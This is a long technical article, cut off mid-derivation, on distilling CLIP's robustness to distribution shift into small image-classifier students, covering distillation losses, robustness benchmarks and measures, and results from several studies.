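# Distilling out-of-distribution robustness from vision-language foundation models into small students

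## What is a small model meant to inherit from CLIP, and how is it measured?

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs or internal features of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to compress an accurate teacher that is too large or too slow for a phone or a camera into a student small enough to run there. CLIP, an image-and-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, is an attractive teacher because it keeps much of its accuracy when images change in style, source or quality. Most image classifiers lose a good deal of theirs, so one that recognises bananas in photographs may well fail on a drawing of a banana.

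Researchers call such a change a distribution shift, and they call the test images out-of-distribution because they differ in kind from the training images. Robustness here usually means accuracy under a shift that nobody designed to fool the model. Resistance to deliberately deceptive images is a separate property called adversarial robustness. The ordinary, in-distribution images nearly always come from ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes and separate photographs for testing. Several groups have tried to pass CLIP's robustness to small students by distillation. Their success depends partly on the measure, because the common measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

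### Soft labels and the distillation loss

An image classifier outputs one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Ordinary training compares these probabilities with a hard label, which assigns a probability of one to the correct class, such as BMW, and zero to every other class.

A trained network's output contains information that a hard label lacks. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that a good classifier may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but one still many times larger than its probability of being a carrot. The ratios between the probabilities of wrong answers reflect how the network generalises. Hinton and colleagues therefore trained the student on all the teacher's probabilities, which they called soft targets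 and many people now call soft labels. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) adds that if several classes get a high probability, the image probably lies close to a boundary between them.

A confident teacher creates a difficulty here. Its probabilities for the wrong classes are so close to zero that they hardly affect the student's training. The remedy is to divide every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

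p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_k is the logit for class k. Suppose the logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 6, 2 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 98%, 1.8% and 0.2%. At T = 4 they become 63%, 23% and 14%, so the order of the wrong answers now has some effect on training. The student trains at the same raised temperature and uses T = 1 afterwards.

The usual loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, has two terms:

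L = λ · CE(label, student) + (1 − λ) · T² · KL(teacher ‖ student)

CE is the cross-entropy on the hard label, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k), where p is the teacher's softened probabilities and q is the student's. It is zero when the two agree on every class and grows as they move apart. Hinton and colleagues wrote the second term as a cross-entropy with the soft targets, which differs from the KL divergence only by an amount that depends on the teacher alone, so the student's gradients are the same. The factor T² compensates for the gradients from the soft targets shrinking in proportion to 1/T². The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the labels. *Distilling Out-of-Distribution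 Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which distills CLIP into smaller classifiers, starts from the plain sum of the two terms.

The temperature also affects how much each of the teacher's logits matters. At very high temperatures, minimising the soft term amounts to minimising the squared difference between the student's and teacher's logits, after each set is shifted to have a mean of zero. At lower temperatures, the very negative logits matter much less. Hinton and colleagues found that intermediate temperatures, between 2.5 and 4, worked best for a student with only 30 units per layer. They took this as a sign that a student too small to capture everything in the teacher's output does better to ignore some of it.

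The transfer set is the set of inputs on which the student is trained to match the teacher. The soft term needs no labels, so in principle the set could contain any images, though the teacher's original training data is a common choice.

Two small experiments that Hinton and colleagues reported in 2015 show why a student might be expected to learn more than its transfer set contains. Both used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In the first, a large network trained on digits shifted by up to two pixels made 67 errors on the test set, while a smaller network trained on labels alone, without regularisation, made 146. When the small network also had to match the large network's soft targets, it made 74 errors, closing about 91% of the gap, although its transfer set contained no shifted digits. In the second experiment, they removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student still classified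 98.6% of the test 3s correctly once they had corrected a single parameter, the bias for the class "3". The teacher's soft targets for other digits had evidently carried much of the information about what a 3 looks like. However, the test digits came from the same source as the training digits, so neither experiment directly tests robustness to distribution shift.

### How CLIP becomes a classifier

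Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet and trained CLIP on these pairs, without using ImageNet's labels. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together to map their inputs to vectors in a shared space. Each step of this contrastive training takes a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs and computes the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, between every image and every text. It then raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of the mismatched ones, which in effect trains the model to match each image to its caption, and each caption to its image, from the whole batch.

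CLIP can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names into a template such as "A photo of a {label}", and the text encoder turns each resulting sentence into a vector. The image encoder turns the picture into a vector too. The logit for each class is the similarity between the picture's vector and that class's sentence vector, multiplied by a constant that CLIP learned in training. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by using this template instead of the bare class name, and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 templates.

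The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network that, unlike CLIP, was trained on the 1.28 million labelled photographs. Zero-shot CLIP produces 1,000 class probabilities like any other ImageNet classifier, so it fits into the distillation loss above without changes.

CLIP stands out when the test images differ from ImageNet's. Radford and colleagues compared models on seven test sets of images collected in different ways. A ResNet-101, a deeper relative of the ResNet-50, made five times as many mistakes on these sets as on ImageNet's validation images. Zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. But the largest transformer version of CLIP took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors. Students can be much smaller than their teachers. Zhou and colleagues, for example,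 trained a ResNet-34 with roughly a fourteenth of the parameters of its CLIP teacher.

### The test sets

The experiments repeatedly use seven image datasets. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) divides such datasets into natural shifts, which consist of unmodified images, and synthetic shifts, which consist of existing images altered by computer.

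| Test set | What its makers did | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | Repeated ImageNet's collection procedure to get a fresh test set, with small differences in the crowdsourcing | Natural |
| ImageNet-R | Gathered renditions (paintings, sculptures, patterns) of 200 ImageNet classes | Natural |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Gathered black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes | Natural |
| ImageNet-A | Downloaded real images of 200 ImageNet classes and kept only those that a ResNet-50 misclassifies | Natural, but filtered |
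| ObjectNet | Had crowdworkers photograph everyday objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints; 113 classes overlap with ImageNet | Natural |
| ImageNet-C | Applied 15 types of corruption, among them noise, blur and simulated weather, to ImageNet's validation images | Synthetic |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Applied style transfer to ImageNet images, which keeps the shapes and replaces the textures | Synthetic |

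Robustness to synthetic shifts poorly predicts robustness to natural ones. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Across the models with some special training, robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. A student that improves on ImageNet-C may therefore be no better at recognizing sketches, and an average over all seven sets would hide that.

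ImageNet-A needs separate handling because the way its images were chosen distorts the results. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) built the dataset by downloading images from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, then deleting every image that a ResNet-50 classified correctly or whose true class it gave more than 15% confidence. That left 7,500 images. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) describes the scoring, which counts only the 200 classes present and zeroes out a model's outputs for the rest. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate on ImageNet than the ResNet-50 score close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A, while above that level each further point on ImageNet brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Many students are about as strong as the ResNet-50, so a small improvement in their ordinary accuracy can look like a large gain in robustness.

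Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C in 2019 along with its score, the mean corruption error. The dataset has 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. For each type, the model's error rates over the five levels are summed and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012. The mean corruption error is the average of these 15 ratios, times 100. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better, unlike with accuracy. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the mean. The score does not adjust for a model's error on clean images, so a network that is simply better at ImageNet will usually have a lower mean corruption error too.

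### Three measures that can disagree

The simplest measure is raw accuracy under distribution shift, such as the percentage of sketches a model classifies correctly. People who have to classify sketches will care about this number most. But it doesn't separate robustness from general accuracy, since a model that is better at everything will also be better at sketches.

Dividing a model's accuracy under shift by its ordinary accuracy is an attempt to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues describe two models whose ranking depends on whether this ratio or raw accuracy under shift is used. One model falls from 80% to 75% under shift, and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is one point more accurate under shift, but the first keeps 94% of its ordinary accuracy, compared with 84% for the second, and they would call the first more robust.

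Their own measure, effective robustness, starts from an observation about standard models, meaning networks trained on ImageNet without any special technique for robustness. If one plots the accuracy of 78 such models on ImageNet against their accuracy on a shifted set, the points fall close to a line. On ImageNet-V2 the fit is almost perfect, and on ObjectNet ordinary accuracy accounts for 95% of the variation. The line, written β, gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard model with a given ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is what a model achieves beyond it:

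ρ = accuracy under shift − β(ordinary accuracy)

Taori and colleagues fit the line after rescaling both axes with the logit function, ln(a / (1 − a)) for an accuracy a, because the points lie straighter there. For a worked example an unscaled line will do. Let the expected shifted accuracy be 1.2 times the ordinary accuracy minus 50, all in percentage points, and take two invented models:

| | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Ratio | Expected from the line | Effective robustness |
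|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 48 | 0.60 | 46 | +2 |
| Model B | 70 | 40 | 0.57 | 34 | +6 |

Model A has higher raw accuracy and a higher ratio, but Model B has higher effective robustness. The ratio is misleading here because the line is steep, so even a standard model's ratio rises with its ordinary accuracy. Such a model would keep 49% of its accuracy at an ordinary accuracy of 70%, and 58% at 80%. Some of Model A's advantage on the ratio therefore comes from being a stronger classifier.

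The same arithmetic applies to a student before and after distillation. Suppose an undistilled student scores 70 on ordinary images and 34 on shifted ones, exactly on the line, and distillation raises these scores to 74 and 40. Taori and colleagues call the six-point gain under shift relative robustness. The line predicts 4.8 of those points from the higher ordinary accuracy, which leaves an effective robustness of 1.2. If the teacher scores 60 on the shifted set, the student has closed 6 of the 26 points between them. Its share of the gap closed is a respectable 23%, even though it has gained hardly any effective robustness.

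Effective robustness can also make a model look better than it is. Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks, which are trained on deliberately altered images, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames. Yet those built on the ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the plain version. Their standard accuracy had also fallen, so the line predicted even lower accuracy on those frames than they achieved. Taori and colleagues therefore say that a useful technique should raise both effective and relative robustness.

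The line also depends on which images are used to measure ordinary accuracy. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) reports that when Shi and colleagues used both ImageNet and the photo collection YFCC-15M as the baseline, no model, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the rest. So "CLIP is robust" means only that CLIP loses less accuracy than ImageNet-trained models do when the images move away from ImageNet.

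### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

A drawing of a banana is much less unusual for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pictures from the internet, than for a model trained on ImageNet photographs. This difference may explain why CLIP is more robust to such images.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested several possible explanations for CLIP's robustness. Compared with a standard classifier, CLIP trains on far more images, from a more diverse distribution, with captions instead of labels and a contrastive loss, and it uses text prompts at test time. Any of these differences might be responsible.

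Of the possible explanations for CLIP's robustness, training set size was the easiest to set aside. Taori and colleagues had trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, down to a thirty-second of the images. Accuracy fell, but the models stayed on the linear trend between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 accuracy. They had also tested a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from an internal Google collection, and its effective robustness was slightly negative (−0.23 points).

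To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues compared training on the same images with and without text. Many ImageNet photographs come from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them and called the result ImageNet-Captions. They then trained a CLIP model on the images and captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same image encoder on the images and class labels. Both models lay on roughly the same line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP, so captions do not make a model robust if the images are ImageNet's. The best caption-trained model scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch.

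In one variant of this experiment, Fang and colleagues took the text encoder from OpenAI's robust CLIP, which had been trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and trained a new image encoder against it on ImageNet-Captions. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness, whether they froze the text encoder or kept training it. This matters for distillation because a new image model can train against a robust CLIP's text encoder without gaining effective robustness.

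Changing the images had the opposite effect. Fang and colleagues trained an image encoder, without a language model, on the nearly 15 million pictures of YFCC-15M without their captions. They then taught it ImageNet's classes using only images whose title or description contained a class name. The resulting model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift, while a CLIP model trained on the same collection with full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness. Prompts and the contrastive loss contributed little or nothing to it. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, much as mixing in random guesses would.

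The case rests on models far weaker than the original CLIP, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on CLIP's 400 million training pairs because OpenAI has not released them. Later comparisons of stronger models are still consistent with it. Crabbé and colleagues examined CLIP models with five architectures and six web-scale or otherwise diverse training sets, and nearly all were robust by both the ratio and effective robustness. The models trained on ImageNet-Captions, or on ImageNet with labels, had no effective robustness and typically lost more than half of their accuracy under shift. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models on ten visual factors such as colour, texture and pose. The CLIP models were more robust than other models on six of the ten factors, and their robustness varied with the source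 of their training images. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion images from LAION, a web collection, shared a single trend, while models trained on OpenAI's data followed another.

### What training on ImageNet does to CLIP

Further training on ImageNet alone reduces CLIP's robustness, as might be expected if that robustness comes from diverse training images. Radford and colleagues kept CLIP's image encoder fixed and fitted a new final layer to ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%. It also rose on ImageNet-V2, the set that most resembles ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. Average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly.

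Training the whole network reduces robustness more. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned every layer of the same CLIP model on ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but average accuracy over the five natural shifts in the table above fell from 73.4% to 68.6%, and accuracy on ImageNet-A fell by more than 12 points. ImageNet accuracy also doesn't reveal how much robustness is lost. For a smaller CLIP model, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracies under shift that differed by as much as 8 points.

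Studies disagree on how much of CLIP's advantage in effective robustness survives further training. Radford and colleagues judged it almost entirely gone after the final layer was trained on all of ImageNet. Crabbé and colleagues, with a larger pool of models, found it reduced but still significant after fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues recovered it by averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models equally. The averaged model reached 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% under shift, better than either original or fine-tuned model on both measures. A small student with a different architecture can't use this method because it has no robust set of weights to average with.

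A small student starts from a worse position than a fine-tuned CLIP, which at least begins with what it learned from the web. In the typical experiment, the student trains only on ImageNet photographs. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, deliberately avoid using CLIP's training data. Any robustness the student gains from CLIP must therefore come through CLIP's outputs on ordinary photographs. The digit experiments of 2015 give some reason to think that those outputs could transfer robustness, since a student learned to recognise a 3 from soft labels on other digits. Fang and colleagues trained an image encoder on ImageNet pictures against CLIP's own text encoder, and their result gives a reason to doubt it.

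## How much robustness passes over when the student copies the teacher on ordinary images?

Zhou and colleagues tested this directly in a NeurIPS 2023 paper. Their teacher was CLIP ViT-L/14, whose image encoder is a large vision transformer, a network that divides an image into square patches, here 14 pixels wide, and combines information across them. They froze the teacher and trained four smaller students on ImageNet's training images alone, using the plain sum of the two loss terms. The students included two convolutional networks, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, and a smaller vision transformer, ViT-B.

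### Better on renditions, worse elsewhere

The clearest gains came on the renditions in ImageNet-R. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 36.1% of them correctly and the distilled one 47.0%, while the teacher managed 87.7%. The share of the gap closed is therefore

(47.0 − 36.1) / (87.7 − 36.1) = 10.9 / 51.6 ≈ 21%

The ViT-B student closed about 25% of its own gap on the same images. These are real improvements for students distilled on ordinary ImageNet, and they are evidence against the more pessimistic reading of Fang and colleagues' experiments. But the distilled ResNet-50 still trailed its teacher by more than 40 points.

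Distillation made the ViT-B student better at recognising paintings but worse on other test sets. Its accuracy on the filtered photographs of ImageNet-A fell from 19.0% to 16.0%. Its mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, which contains noisy, blurred and otherwise damaged photographs, rose from 54.5 to 61.5. That is about 13% more errors, measured relative to AlexNet's, than it would have made without distillation.

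Zhou and colleagues were surprised that plain distillation made a ResNet-34 more robust than state-of-the-art regularisation methods did, given how much larger the teacher is. They still judged that matching the teacher on ordinary images is "inadequate for out-of-distribution robustness", and added adversarially altered images to the transfer set. Both conclusions are fair, because closing a fifth to a quarter of the gap on renditions is more than one might expect from a student this small, but leaves most of the gap open.

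### Doubts about the baselines and the teacher's scores

The size of any gain depends on how good the undistilled student was. The ResNet-34 baseline scored only 66.5% on ImageNet, nearly ten points below the original ResNet-50's 76.2%. In a separate comparison of teachers, every teacher that Zhou and colleagues tried raised this student to between 72% and 74%. Since very different teachers all produced such large gains, the baseline may have been low. The distilled students may also have trained for longer. Zhou and colleagues' appendix on training settings does not give the number of epochs (passes through the training images) for these students. A fair control would be a ResNet-34 trained on labels alone, for the same number of epochs and with the same image augmentation. Without that result, some of the ResNet-34's improvement could come from better training rather than from CLIP.

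This doubt applies less to the other three students. The four students gained an average of 2.5 points in ImageNet accuracy, based on the table's individual rows (its printed average is 2.1). The ResNet-34 contributed at least half of the total gain of about ten points. The other three averaged roughly one point, so their baselines show no comparable sign of undertraining.

Higher ImageNet accuracy would by itself account for some of the ResNet-50's 10.9-point gain on ImageNet-R, and the experiment includes no fitted line for subtracting that part. If the ResNet-50 gained 1.5 points on ImageNet, and each of those points normally brings two on ImageNet-R, ordinary accuracy would explain three of the 10.9 points. Each ImageNet point would have to bring more than seven to explain the whole gain. Both inputs are guesses, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that most of the gain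 is effective robustness.

The ResNet-34 offers firmer evidence, because Zhou and colleagues distilled it from several teachers. It reached 41.2% on ImageNet-R with CLIP as the teacher, and 37.8% with a ViT-B teacher trained on adversarially altered images. Both students started from the same baseline and had nearly the same ordinary accuracy, so neither factor can explain the 3.4-point gap. Unless the gap is due to chance, something in CLIP's outputs on ordinary photographs must have helped. The comparison probably understates CLIP's contribution, because the other teacher was also trained to be robust.

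The teacher's 87.7% on ImageNet-R is probably a zero-shot score, since Zhou and colleagues describe their teacher as zero-shot CLIP and the diagram of their method shows the prompt "A photo of a {object}". In Radford and colleagues' test, fitting a new final layer to ImageNet lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-R by 4.7 points. If Zhou and colleagues' teacher did have a fitted layer, and its zero-shot accuracy was really about 92%, the ResNet-50 would have closed 19% of the gap instead of 21%, so the uncertainty hardly affects the result.

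Zhou and colleagues report no repeated seeds or error bars for these runs. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images, so two runs that differ only in seed can end with different accuracies. Chance is unlikely to explain a gain of 10.9 points. The ViT-B's three-point loss on ImageNet-A is less certain. ImageNet-A is large enough that the sampling error on each of the two scores is only about half a point, but we can't tell from single runs how much the scores would change with another seed.

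### Do more elaborate losses transfer more?

Plain distillation is the oldest method, and researchers have since proposed many replacements for its loss. *ShiftKD* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023; published in *Neural Networks* in 2025) compared a large number of them under distribution shift, with three seeds for each. The teacher was a ResNet-50 trained first on ImageNet and then on each of the benchmark's datasets, and the main student was a ResNet-18. The study shows whether the choice of loss matters when a student is tested on unfamiliar images, but it can't show how well CLIP's robustness transfers because CLIP wasn't the teacher.

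Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift. Let v stand for features of an image that do not determine its class, such as style or background colour. Let φ be the distribution of the training images and ψ that of the test images. In a diversity shift, the test images have features that never occurred in training, as when a student trained on photographs and paintings meets cartoons. The size of the shift is

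F_div = ½ ∫ |φ(v) − ψ(v)| dv

where the integral runs over the features that occur in only one of the two distributions. In a correlation shift, the same features occur in both, but their relation to the class changes:

F_cor = ½ ∫ √(φ(v) ψ(v)) · Σ_y |φ(y|v) − ψ(y|v)| dv

This integral is over the features the two distributions share, and φ(y|v) is the probability of class y given feature v. Sketches and renditions, where CLIP does so well, are mainly diversity shifts for a student trained on photographs.

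Three of the five datasets test diversity shift. PACS has seven object classes in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, OfficeHome has 65 classes in four styles, and DomainNet has 345 in six. The other two test correlation shift. In CelebA-Blond, blond hair correlates with one gender in the training images but not in the test images. In ColorMNIST, a digit's colour usually matches its label in training but usually doesn't in testing.

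| Dataset | ResNet-18 without distillation (%) | ResNet-18 with plain distillation (%) | ResNet-50 teacher (%) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 75.99 | 81.12 | 82.59 | 78% |
| OfficeHome | 63.47 | 65.44 | 70.74 | 27% |
| DomainNet | 34.42 | 37.50 | 38.80 | 70% |
| CelebA-Blond | 83.91 | 84.55 | 84.74 | 77% |
| ColorMNIST | 11.01 | 12.86 | 11.93 | Not meaningful |

Most of these shares are far above the 21% that the ResNet-50 student achieved with CLIP, but the comparison is misleading because the gaps differ so much in size. The ResNet-50 teacher was only 6.6 points ahead of its student on PACS, whereas CLIP was 51.6 points ahead on ImageNet-R, and CLIP's student gained twice as many points. A student can quite easily close most of a small gap to a teacher trained on the same images, but closing a wide gap is much harder when the teacher learned from images the student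 never sees.

The ColorMNIST results need a different interpretation from the rest because both the teacher and the distilled student score far below chance. The dataset has two classes, so guessing would give about 50%, but the teacher scored 11.93%. It had learned to rely on colour, which is misleading in the test images, and the student learned to do the same. The student's accuracy is slightly higher than the teacher's, but the difference has little practical meaning at this level.

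Averaged over the five datasets, plain distillation scored 56.3%, compared with 53.8% for the undistilled student and 57.8% for the teacher. None of the 15 more elaborate losses beat it. Two tied with it: Probabilistic Knowledge Transfer, which copies the teacher's similarity score for each pair of images, and Multi-Level Logit Distillation, which aligns the logits in several ways at once. Six more came within about half a point. Three scored below the undistilled student: Relation Knowledge Distillation (50.4%), FitNet (51.0%) and Activation Boundaries (51.4%).

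The average includes ColorMNIST, where a higher score means little. Without that dataset, four of the complicated losses beat plain distillation. The best of them, Neuron Selectivity Transfer, which matches the pattern of activity inside the two networks, leads by only half a point. That is about the spread between seeds on PACS, so even without ColorMNIST there is no strong reason to prefer a complicated loss. No method was best on every dataset. Neuron Selectivity Transfer was best on PACS, Multi-Level Logit Distillation on DomainNet, and FitNet, one of the worst overall, on CelebA-Blond.

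The weaker losses may do worse partly because of which layer of the teacher they copy. Zhang and colleagues added a feature-matching term to plain distillation on PACS and varied the layer. Plain distillation reached 81.1% accuracy, which fell to between 71.7% and 75.7% when the student matched any of the first three groups of layers and rose to 82.1% when it matched the last group. The researchers suggest that the early layers carry details of style that mislead the student when the style changes.

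Other choices affected the results far more than the loss did. When Zhang and colleagues replaced stochastic gradient descent with Adam, the distilled student's accuracy on PACS fell from 81.1% to 61.6%. Without pretraining on ImageNet, the student's accuracy was only 38.2%. Standard automatic augmentation, which randomly changes the training images with rotations, colour shifts and the like, raised the five-dataset average to 57.3%, a point above the best loss. Adding Gaussian noise reduced it to 45.0%. Effects this large make the missing details in Zhou and colleagues' experiment more worrying, because a difference in training recipe between the distilled and undistilled students could easily outweigh the effect of the teacher.

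The benefit of plain distillation varied a good deal between students. The ResNet-18 gained 5.1 points on PACS, but a ResNet-34 gained only 0.8. Two small MobileNets, networks designed for phones, gained 0.8 and 2.2 points, and two narrow variants of the ResNet lost 0.1 and 0.7. A more accurate teacher didn't reliably produce a better student. A ResNeXt-50 teacher was slightly more accurate on PACS than the ResNet-50 (83.3% against 82.6%), but the ResNet-18 distilled from it reached 78.8%, compared with 81.1% for the one distilled from the ResNet-50.

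*ShiftKD* covers more than 30 methods only in a broad sense of "method". The count includes 16 distillation losses (including the plain one), ways of augmenting or pruning the training data, and options such as the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their negative findings hold for their particular settings. An elaborate loss might still help when the teacher differs from its student as much as CLIP does.

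### Longer training can shrink the gap

*ShiftKD* did not vary how long the student trains. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, August 2026) examined this in a smaller and rather different experiment. The students were ViT-S networks, which are small vision transformers, trained on 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes (ImageNet-100). The teacher was a network of the same size that had learned, without labels, to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet-100 pictures. Unlike CLIP, it was not trained on images from the wider web.

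The student copied only the teacher's attention maps, which record how much each patch of an image draws on every other patch, and not its class probabilities or features. The loss combined cross-entropy on the labels with a KL divergence between the two networks' attention maps, averaged over all layers. Ponnock compared these students with fine-tuned ones, which started from the teacher's weights and trained on the labels, and with students trained from scratch. The gap in this experiment is therefore between the attention-copying student and the fine-tuned student, not between student and teacher.

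Li and colleagues found in 2024 that students of this kind nearly match fine-tuned ones on ordinary images but fall behind under distribution shift. Ponnock's students did the same at first. Training stopped automatically once accuracy on ordinary validation images had gone 25 epochs without improving by at least 0.1 points. The three students, each trained with a different seed, stopped at very different times, and the one that stopped earliest had the largest gap. Ponnock then reran all three for the full 300 epochs. The gaps below are differences in the ratio of shifted to ordinary accuracy, averaged over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-V2.

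| Seed | Automatic stop | Gap at the stop (points) | Gap after 300 epochs (points) | Ordinary accuracy of the attention-copying student, at the stop and after 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Epoch 145 | 5.75 | 0.44 | 82.5%, then 88.5% |
| Second | Epoch 220 | 3.23 | 0.13 | 86.1%, then 87.9% |
| Third | Epoch 290 | 1.81 | 1.10 | 88.0%, then 88.3% |

Before training, Ponnock set one point as the smallest gap that would count. With full training, the gap fell below one point for two seeds and stayed just above it for the third. The gaps for those first two seeds were also statistically indistinguishable from zero. Comparing checkpoints (copies of a network saved during training) with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images gave similar results. At the highest accuracy both kinds of student reached, the gaps were between −0.3 and 0.5 points.

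The students copied the attention maps long before they became robust. In the run that Ponnock followed most closely, one of the main measures of attention structure settled by epoch 24, while robustness peaked at epoch 294. Even at the early stops, the copied maps were about 97 times closer to the teacher's, measured by KL divergence, than the fine-tuned student's maps were. Ponnock also added a penalty that made the patches attend to more varied places. This changed the maps considerably but had no detectable effect on robustness when ordinary accuracy was equal, though with three seeds the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points. The results fit Ponnock's view that robustness depended on features the student learned slowly on its own, but the experiment did not measure those features directly.

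The link between training length and robustness depends on how robustness is measured. Ponnock uses "effective robustness" for the ratio, whereas Taori and colleagues use it for accuracy beyond a fitted line. Over 15 runs, the ratio rose almost in step with the epoch at which training stopped (correlation 0.978). When Ponnock recalculated robustness as the distance from a fitted line, the correlation became negative, between −0.56 and −0.85 depending on which models set the line. Longer training did raise accuracy under shift, but by less than the rise in ordinary accuracy would predict. The negative figures are only a rough check, because the 24 models available for the fit are too alike to fix the line precisely. The comparisons after 300 epochs are more reliable, because by then the attention-copying and fine-tuned students had similar ordinary accuracy and the two definitions mostly agree.

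A short run distilling CLIP can therefore understate how much accuracy under shift a student will eventually reach, and stopping when ordinary accuracy levels off makes the problem worse. This may not fully apply to CLIP, since a student that copies class probabilities from a web-trained teacher could develop on a different schedule. Ponnock predicts that longer training would also narrow the gap in the much larger networks that Li and colleagues used, but has not tested this. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many epochs their students trained for, so the 21% share may be too low if all their models trained briefly, or too high if the distilled students trained for longer than the baselines.

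The students in the two experiments also improved on similar kinds of images. After full training, Ponnock's attention-copying students kept about 50% of their ordinary accuracy on ImageNet-R, compared with 39% for students trained from scratch. Both kinds kept about 12% on ImageNet-A. On corrupted images, the attention-copying students kept about 71%, slightly less than the 72% kept by the one student from scratch that Ponnock tested. Zhou and colleagues' ViT-B also improved on renditions, but it lost accuracy on ImageNet-A and on corruptions. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the experiments used very different teachers and copied different things from them. In both studies, the corruption figures also rest on a single run of the undistilled student. Still, neither experiment suggests that a student that gets better at recognising drawings will also cope better with noise and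 blur.

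## Why does agreement on ordinary images not settle behaviour under shift?

When the transfer set contains only photographs, the student can copy CLIP's responses to them perfectly and still respond to a drawing quite differently from CLIP. A model with two weights is enough to show how this happens.

### A worked example

Suppose every input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the teacher outputs x₁. The student outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and learns w₁ and w₂ from the teacher's outputs. In every transfer input, x₁ and x₂ are equal. For an image classifier, x₁ might stand for an object's shape and x₂ for its texture, which are correlated in photographs but not in drawings.

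Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent reduces half the squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's. On the input (t, t) the student's error is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)t, and the gradient for each weight is this error times t. Because the two gradients are always equal, the weights rise together until each reaches 0.5. The student then matches the teacher on every input of the form (t, t). But on the input (t, −t) the teacher outputs t and the student outputs 0.

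More test inputs from the same source would not reveal the problem, because they would also have the form (t, t). Any two weights that add up to one fit such inputs perfectly. The weights (1, 0) reproduce the teacher everywhere, while (0, 1) give −t on the input (t, −t), the opposite of the teacher's output. This is called underdetermination, meaning that many students fit the teacher equally well on the transfer set but differ elsewhere. Adding the single transfer input (1, 0) removes it here. The teacher outputs 1 on that input, so w₁ must be 1, and w₂ must then be 0 to fit the old inputs.

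Phuong and Lampert proved a general version of this for linear classifiers in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021). A student whose weights start at zero learns the projection of the teacher's weight vector onto the span of the transfer inputs. In the example, the inputs span only the direction (1, 1), and the projection of (1, 0) onto it is (0.5, 0.5). If the inputs span the whole space, the student recovers the teacher's weights exactly.

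*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) extends the result to a student that starts anywhere. If w₀ is the student's starting point, w* the teacher's weights and P the projection onto the data span, the student ends at

w₀ + P(w* − w₀)

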